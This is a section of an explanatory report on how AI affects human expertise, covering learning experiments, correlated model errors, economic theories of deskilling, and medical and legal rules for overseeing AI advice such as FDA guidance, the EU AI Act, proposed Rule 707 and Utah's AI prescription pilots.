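The concern for trainees is whether they will acquire a skill, since they don't yet have it to lose. AI often improves their work while they are using it. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, found a measurable benefit for junior endoscopists. Whether trainees also learn from using AI is a separate question, which researchers have tested more directly outside medicine.

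Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish secondary school. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, its users scored 17% lower than the students who had used only books and notes. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

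In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those who worked without one. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

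Both experiments tested beginners over a short period, so neither shows what happens over ten years of professional training. They do suggest that an assistant that supplies answers can prevent learning that would occur if it supplied hints instead. Go professionals improved by studying with open-source programs, but they also had to play their tournament games unaided, so they had to keep practising the skill itself.

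#### The jobs that train specialists

Many professions train people by paying them to do routine work under a specialist's supervision. A junior lawyer, for example, reviews contracts and learns to recognize unusual clauses. If AI can review contracts more cheaply, a firm has less reason to hire junior lawyers, even if it will need senior ones later. Each firm may also hope that its competitors will do the training.

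In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing junior staff, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Some of the occupations, such as customer service, also rarely lead to a specialist career.

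Doctors in training may get less practice even if they keep their posts. The Swedish mammography trial cut radiologists' reading by 44%. If a hospital adopted the same arrangement and kept all its radiologists, each would read just over half as many mammograms as before. The trial didn't measure the effect on trainees. A hospital could make up for the lost practice by having trainees read old cases with known outcomes. They might learn more per hour from these than from routine screening, where nearly every image is normal.

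### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

AI may shift the need for human skill from one part of a job to another. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

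Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments. AI can suggest a hundred proteins in an afternoon, but somebody still has to make each one and test it in a living system, which takes much longer than it takes a mathematician to check a proof.

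Checking AI's output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking and 46% spent more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking still gains five and a quarter hours, a large saving. But checking requires scientists to know their subject well, and they may know it less well if they stop doing the analysis themselves.

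The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The researchers recruited the sample through online panels, which may over-represent heavy AI users, and many of the researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The growing backlog is harder to dismiss as promotion. It could even be good news, because scientists with more ideas can test the best ones first if they can identify them.

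Chat records give more direct evidence of how users check AI answers. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, for example by asking for a correction or a clarification. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. That is sensible, but the records don't show what scientists checked outside the chat.

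Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% thought they had adequate training in them.

### Ownership, access and understanding

If machines do more of the expert work, it matters who controls them. Here, a company owns a model if it holds the trained parameters and decides who may use them. People have access if they can use the model at a price they can afford. They have understanding if they can explain why its answers are right or do the work without it. Any one of ownership, access and understanding can be limited to a few people or companies while another is widespread.

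#### Who owns the strongest models

A few companies own the best general-purpose models. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places in Artificial Analysis's ranking of publicly available models. Training a competing model takes so much computing power that most universities and companies cannot do it.

Competition among the leading AI companies limits what any one of them can do with its position. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked third overall, but it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. A customer who disliked one company's prices or policies could switch to another without losing much.

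Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further weaken the leaders' control. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Once people have downloaded such a model, its developer can't withdraw it or change how it answers.

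The three-month gap is an average over many tests, so it may not hold in the one domain where someone needs depth. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. How much a delay matters also depends on the use. Three months is a short wait for a hospital getting a better diagnostic model, because most medical advances take years to arrive. A company defending its network against an attacker with a better model could lose a great deal in that time.

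The gap could also widen if the few developers who give away their models, which are very expensive to train, stop doing so or cannot get enough chips to train new ones.

#### Who can use them

Raschka's comparison leaves out models that the public can't use. The 3SUM algorithm came from an internal Anthropic research model, and OpenAI also used an internal model for its attempt on 4,000 open problems. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking while only selected users could try it. A company may hold a model back for good reasons, such as the risk that criminals would use it to break into computers, but while it does, its staff and chosen partners have access to deeper expertise than anyone else.

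Access to the same model doesn't guarantee the same depth of expertise, because hard problems can take a lot of computation. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for its Navier–Stokes result. A mathematician with an ordinary subscription to the same model could have asked the same question and made no progress. Codreanu and colleagues mention a related worry that the cost of computing will widen the gap between rich and poor laboratories.

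Access to narrow scientific systems ranges from free to tightly restricted. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and put its predicted protein structures in a free database. It announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without releasing the code, and scientists could use the system only through a website that limited what they could do. DeepMind later gave academics the code and, on request, the parameters, but not for commercial use. Other researchers have since built similar systems, such as Boltz, that companies can use freely. Restricting a scientific system may therefore delay others more than it excludes them, at least when the data needed to train it are public.

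#### Who understands the answers

People can own or have access to an AI system and its results without understanding the expertise behind them. Anyone can download the Go program KataGo and inspect every parameter, yet its weakness against the ring attack went unnoticed for years. Anyone can also download the code of the machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can rely on the theorem without knowing why its hardest estimate is true.

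Companies that own models don't necessarily understand them either. DeepMind describes the reason for its hurricane model's accuracy as an open research question. But a company can have an advantage in explaining how its model works, because it can study the model's internal workings in ways that customers of a closed system can't. Schut and colleagues needed this kind of access to AlphaZero to look for ideas they could teach grandmasters.

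Even if everyone could afford excellent advice, few people might understand it. Access may be enough for a patient who wants the right treatment, but a profession also needs members who understand the advice well enough to notice when it is wrong.

### Many people, one adviser

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes, and AI models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they came from different companies, so models may be becoming more alike as they improve.

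Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlations of this kind into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k judges make errors with an average correlation of r, their votes count as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Nine judges therefore count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated and as one if they are perfectly correlated. Kohli had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, a thousand models would count as fewer than three.

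The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 questions, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% would have been wrong if the models' errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Panels of people did better, with ten people providing the equivalent of four to six votes. These people were ordinary annotators, not specialists. The answer counted as correct was the one most of a hundred such people had chosen, which probably makes the human panels look better than they were. Specialists who trained at the same schools from the same textbooks may also share many errors.

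#### Why adding models helps so little

The average correlation between pairs of models can miss how often all the models fail together, which matters most. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair has exactly one failure in common. If all three pairs share the same failure, nobody could get that question right by choosing among the models' answers, so the best possible score is 75%. If each pair shares a different failure, at least one model is right on every question, and the best possible score is 100%, even though the pairwise correlations are the same.

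Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same question. They all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, roughly two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. On a well-known set of science questions, with the multiple-choice options removed, all the models were wrong on about 13% of the questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above about 87%.

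When models give different answers, someone has to work out which one is right. The best of 15 models scored 92.3% on a mix of standard tests, while choosing a correct answer whenever any of the models gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, but they did almost no better than always using the best model. A user who consults several chatbots has the same difficulty when they disagree.

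Combining people with models is more promising, because they seem to fail on different cases. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that language models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. Among the cases that a model missed, individual doctors named the correct diagnosis 30% to 38% of the time. This gives hospitals a reason to keep doctors who can diagnose without AI, even if the models are more accurate on average. Doctors who learn mainly from the same models may gradually lose the ability to catch what the models miss.

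#### A thousand clinics

Suppose 1,000 clinics each see one patient with the same unusual condition. If each clinic consults its own specialist, and each specialist independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, about 200 patients get bad advice. If all the clinics consult one AI system with a 10% chance of misjudging the condition, the expected number falls to 100. But the system will probably give every patient the same advice, in which case there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 get bad advice.

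The AI system is better for patients on average, but its mistakes are harder to notice. Specialists who disagree give each other a reason to look again, while a thousand identical answers look like a consensus. Once somebody finds a mistake, the developer can correct it for every clinic at once, which is much faster than retraining 200 specialists. Relying on a single system is therefore safest where outcomes are known quickly and somebody is recording them.

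Employers that rely on similar AI advice can also all reject the same applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of their applicants. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this increase is reasonable, because a poor candidate should do badly everywhere. But a good candidate whom the models misjudge would have few places left to apply.

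#### Have AI's errors spread to people?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (GPT-4o, a version of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent votes.

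The comparison probably exaggerates the models' shared bias. If two forecasters both give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both have an error of 0.7, even if 30% was the best forecast anyone could have made. The human figures also come from other studies, which used different questions.

Spiro then tested whether people's forecasts on the website Metaculus had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They had, but no more than one would expect from people moving towards the truth as evidence came in. This is only weakly reassuring, because the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and its "after" forecasts began in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

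Some evidence suggests that AI narrows what specialists work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, found that scientists who use AI have more influence individually, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. Researchers may be moving towards problems with plenty of data, because AI works best on them. Go professionals' openings converged similarly.

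### Three economic theories

Three economic theories differ on what happens to the value of human expertise when machines have it too, largely because each holds different things fixed.

David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) treats a job as a bundle of tasks and assumes that a worker must be able to do all of them. If a machine takes over the easier tasks, the remaining job demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and their pay rises. If it takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify and pay falls. Satellite navigation had this effect on taxi driving because drivers no longer had to memorise a city's streets. In American data covering four decades, Autor and Thompson found that pay rose and employment fell in jobs that lost their less expert tasks, and that the reverse happened in jobs that lost their more expert ones.

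Applied to radiology, the theory predicts that software which clears only the obviously normal scans will reduce the number of radiologists and raise their pay. Software that settles the difficult scans would let less qualified staff do the job for lower pay. The prediction depends on which tasks AI is expert in, which is hard to guess because its abilities are uneven. The theory also assumes that some tasks are left for people.

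#### Workers and problem solvers

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs ask how AI changes the way people divide up work. In their model, each person can solve problems up to some level of difficulty. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who handle routine problems and pass on the ones they can't solve. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who deal only with the problems workers pass on.

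The number of workers a solver can support depends on how often they need help. Suppose each worker can solve 60% of problems, and helping with each of the others takes the solver a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem. The solver can then support 1 / (0.1 × 0.4), or 25 workers. If the workers can solve 80%, the solver can support 50.

Ide and Talamàs compare autonomous AI, which can do a worker's job or a solver's, with AI that can only assist people. Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can direct large numbers of cheap AI workers, while people who know only what the AI knows have to compete with it. Assistive AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get a solver's help without paying for a human one. Autonomous AI produces more in total, so a government that restricted AI to assisting would give up output for a more equal distribution.

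The theory takes what people know as given. In a separate paper, Ide models juniors who learn by working with seniors and lose some chances to learn when their tasks are automated. Ide roughly calculates that this would lower annual American growth per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on how many junior tasks AI takes over. Even the low figure would leave income per person about 2.5% lower after 50 years, but the estimate depends heavily on how much people learn this way.

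#### Knowledge collapse

The most pessimistic theory comes from a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. People who work out a case for themselves also add a little to the shared knowledge, as a programmer does by posting a solution online. They get no reward for that contribution, so they make less effort than would be best for everyone.

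When AI gives people advice on their own cases, they make less effort themselves. They then stop replenishing shared knowledge, which makes effort even less rewarding. If the advice is accurate enough and people reduce their effort readily enough, general knowledge collapses. More accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, even though each piece of advice helps when they get it.

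*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal, cites a 25% decline in public contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, as partial evidence for the theory. The decline is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that programmers know less, because many of the missing questions may already have been answered on the site.

The appraisal also objects that nobody has measured how readily people cut their effort, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. Another objection is that the theory assumes AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AI systems added hundreds of public theorems in a few months of 2026, which is strong evidence against that assumption. A narrower version of the worry remains, because a theorem that nobody understands gives people another result to cite but does little to help them work out the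 next problem themselves.

#### Where they disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over whether more capable AI is always better overall. Ide and Talamàs find that output is higher with autonomous AI, partly because nobody in their main theory can forget or fail to learn. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar assume that knowledge depends on effort, so an initial gain from AI can later become a loss. Autor and Thompson's theory is about pay and employment in particular jobs and doesn't settle this question.

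Experiments on learning could help decide between these theories. If people who use AI learn as much as those who don't, the pessimistic theory no longer has a mechanism. The Turkish and Anthropic experiments suggest that ordinary chatbots can reduce learning, but that a better-designed one need not. The colonoscopy studies don't yet show whether established specialists lose what they already know.

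Deskilling and concentrated ownership could also make each other worse. A hospital can refuse a large price rise if its doctors can still diagnose without AI, but if they have lost that ability, it has to pay or find another supplier. Switching is fairly easy at present because several companies' models are similarly capable, so competition protects the hospital even if its doctors' skills decline. The hospital would be much more exposed to price rises if one company's models became far better than the rest.

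## Laws and professional rules for specialised AI advice

Competition between AI companies may hold prices down, but it doesn't stop patients from getting bad advice. Lawmakers mostly try to prevent bad advice by requiring someone to check the AI system or its output, though their rules differ in what that person has to do.

| Rule | What people must be able to do | Status in early December 2026 |
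|---|---|---|
| US guidance on clinical decision support | A health professional can review the basis of each recommendation | Current, but not legally binding |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | An overseer can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | A judge can decide whether the system's output is reliable enough for a trial | Not adopted |
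| Utah's acne prescription pilot | A physician approves the first prescriptions, then checks fewer | Running since October 2026 |

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises an objection that applies to all four. A law can give people the power to intervene, but it can't ensure that they know when to use it. The article blames deskilling, for which the evidence is mixed. But the objection doesn't depend on deskilling, because someone who checks a deeper expert's advice may never have been able to judge it.

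### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that advise health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of that exemption. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. To be exempt, a program must meet four conditions:

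- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart traces and genetic sequences.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and doesn't replace or direct it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

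Software that reads mammograms, like the system in the Swedish trial, fails the first condition even if it explains its results clearly. A program that works from the radiologist's written report may be exempt.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers identify the information a program uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The program should also point out missing data about the patient. In one of the FDA's examples, an exempt program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. In another, a program ranks depression treatments in much the same way but provides neither the full reports nor the best matches, so the FDA treats it as a device.

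Programs for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can therefore be exempt from regulation, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

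The biggest change from the 2022 guidance concerns programs that give a single recommendation. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) explains that only programs offering a list of options used to qualify, and critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even when guidelines pointed to one treatment. The FDA now says it won't enforce its device rules against programs that give a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. The criticism was reasonable, but a list at least prompts a doctor to compare options. If a program wrongly identifies only one treatment as suitable, it won't show the doctor the alternatives that might have exposed the mistake.

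A doctor can have all the required documents and still be unable to judge a program's advice, because validation studies show how often the program is right across patients but not whether it is right about a particular patient. The FDA partly addresses this by treating a program as a device if professionals can't review the basis for its advice, which lets the agency require evidence that the program is safe and effective. Advice too specialised for doctors to check should therefore get more official scrutiny.

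The FDA's scrutiny of medical AI is often limited. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 authorised AI devices were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated just three using outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, in a regulated way. Doctors who consult chatbots are therefore using systems that the FDA has not assessed as devices.

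### The power to intervene

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system.

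The main competence requirement, in Article 26 of the EU AI Act, is that an organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

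No organisation has to meet these requirements yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works.

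Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since training didn't fully protect the doctors in the Pakistani trial. A second checker may also add less protection than it seems to, because a face recognition program's false matches tend to be people who look alike, and the same faces will probably fool both checkers.

The EU requires human oversight to be effective, not merely available. Regulators have taken a similar view of the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with significant effects on people. According to the World Economic Forum article, a token human review doesn't get around that restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

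Neither law specifies how much competence is enough or requires organisations to measure whether their overseers catch mistakes. The article suggests making reviewers show that they can override the system, and having professionals regularly practise without it, as pilots do. An organisation could also plant known errors in the system's output. Airport security staff are already tested this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases and its reviewer catches 30% of planted errors. If real errors are as easy to detect, about 1.4% of cases will still be wrong after review.

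This test works only when somebody knows which answers are wrong. If no specialist can match the system, an organisation can plant obvious mistakes but not the subtle ones it most needs to detect.

### Reliability shown in advance

In American federal courts, Rule 702 lets an expert testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An expert who relies on an AI system has to show that the system meets this standard too, but a witness who isn't an expert may not have to. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a person who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin's starker example that no rule of evidence squarely prevents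 a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was guilty.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the expert standard to the machine's output. It would also cover an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, an example from Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

The committee revised its draft in May 2026 after a public consultation. Under the new version, whoever offers the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. Under the accompanying note, judges should usually reject output from a system whose reasoning nobody can explain, unless an expert can describe its training and show that its error rate is low. A track record could therefore make up for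 a missing explanation, much as Goldman thought it could for a novice choosing between experts.

But a judge can misunderstand a track record. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. If the police compare one photograph with a database of a million people, they should expect about 100 false matches. Even though the error rate is correct, a match on its own would be very weak evidence against anyone. The draft note partly deals with this by telling judges to ask whether testers validated the system in circumstances similar to the case.

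The draft's defenders expect jurors to have help judging the system. The judge would screen the evidence first, the other side would get notice and could bring its own expert, and the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. But nobody can cross-examine an AI system as they would a human expert, and the note acknowledges that this remains a concern.

The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant because the existing rules for experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Other critics fear that the rule would encourage lawyers to present AI evidence without an expert. The legal scholar Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's reply is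 convincing if judges read the present rules as narrowly as Bellin does.

The committee decided in May not to advance the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated at the time that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

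### Supervision that loosens with a record

New doctors work under close supervision until they have shown they can be trusted with more, and Utah is trying something similar with AI. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

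How much can these checks reveal? If the system makes a mistake in a fraction p of cases, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Cases checked, with no mistakes found | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of a clean record if 1 case in 1,000 is wrong |
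|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |

A clean record for the first 100 patients would rule out a very bad system but not one that gets 2% of prescriptions wrong. Rare mistakes would probably go unnoticed even after 500 patients. These figures also assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If the physician notices only half, 100 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

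The record is much weaker evidence for small groups of patients. For example, some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy. If one patient in 50 is pregnant, the first 100 patients will include about two who are. Even if both decisions are correct, the error rate for pregnant patients could still be up to 78%, at the same level of confidence.

Weekly samples are mainly useful for noticing when a system gets worse. Suppose it writes 200 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20, and a software update raises the error rate to 1%. The physician has an 18% chance of seeing a mistake in any given week, and would take about five and a half weeks on average to find the first one. By then about 11 patients would have received the wrong prescription.

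Utah had already tested a system from the company Doctronic that renews existing prescriptions. Descriptions of its safeguards differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, followed by a random sample of about 10%. The difference matters because 250 patients in total could leave few cases in each class. If they were spread evenly over five classes, 50 cases without an error in one class would be compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

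Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). A mismatch may be the physician's mistake, but even if every mismatch were the system's mistake, a check of 100 patients would have a 37% chance of finding no mistakes.

The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The Utah Department of Commerce replies in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the state vets each company's safety plan, consults specialists and waives its rules only for a limited, closely monitored period. Medical Economics (2026) adds that the Doctronic pilot covers only patients who are stable on their medicines, excludes higher-risk drugs and requires the system to refer worrying cases to a physician. Supporters also argue that without AI renewals,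 some patients may skip doses because they can't renew their prescriptions in time.

The objection about judgement is weaker in Utah than elsewhere, because a physician can usually tell whether an acne prescription is sensible. Staged supervision would provide much less assurance if the system knew more than its supervisors, who would have to track patients' outcomes instead of checking whether they agreed with each decision.

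#### A national version

The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a discussion paper from August that takes medical training, licensing and supervised practice as models. A developer would first test its system on standard benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. Scrutiny would increase with the system's autonomy and with the harm a mistake could do. After release, clinicians might review samples of its work. The FDA may also accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which would make sample reviews like Utah's even more important.

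Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that AI systems for patients may need tighter controls, because people with little medical knowledge are less likely to recognise errors.

The FDA has not yet chosen a baseline. The paper suggests comparing a system with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). A system could match the median clinician but fall short of the panel. Matching the median might be reasonable where patients have no access to a specialist, but it would be a poor reason to replace a good one. The agency took comments until 19 October and describes the paper as a basis for discussion, not draft guidance.

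### Who is liable

In the United States, a doctor who harms a patient is generally liable for malpractice if the care fell below the standard expected of a competent doctor in the same position. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly have to extrapolate from this principle. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors who provide standard care are usually not liable, whether or not the AI recommended it, but those who depart from standard care on the AI's advice are likely to be liable if the patient is harmed.

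If an AI system correctly recommends an unusually high dose of a drug, a doctor who rejects the advice and gives the normal dose will probably not be liable, even if the patient would have done better on the higher one. The law therefore encourages doctors to ignore AI advice in exactly the cases where it may be better than their own judgment. This could change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because a doctor might then be negligent for not consulting it.

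Experiments with mock jurors suggest that rejecting an AI's advice can also be risky. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults descriptions of a doctor who had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting its advice than for rejecting it. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% of participants sided with the patient if AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if AI had missed it too. Jurors in a real trial would hear much more evidence. Still, a radiologist who expected this reaction might accept the software's false alarms to be safe.

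Lawyers remain responsible for what they file, even when AI wrote it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and for standing by those cases afterward. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. This standard is fair for case citations, which anyone can look up, but it is harder to apply to a legal strategy that no lawyer at the firm would have thought of.

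An injured patient may also be able to sue the developer for a defective product, but American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The maker of a drug or device can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, which puts more of the responsibility on the doctor. The EU has gone further towards holding developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and member states must apply it to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

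Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American hospital and doctor groups are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in this, but they are right that liability improves safety only if the person who bears it can do something about the risk. A doctor can notice that a recommended drug conflicts with a patient's allergy but can't discover that a model does badly on a rare disease, which its developer could test for before selling the model.

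If no professional decides whether to follow an AI system's advice, as with most of Nolla's prescriptions after the first 100 patients, there may be no treating doctor to sue. A state can waive its licensing rules for an AI system, but the waiver doesn't by itself determine who must compensate a patient the system harms.
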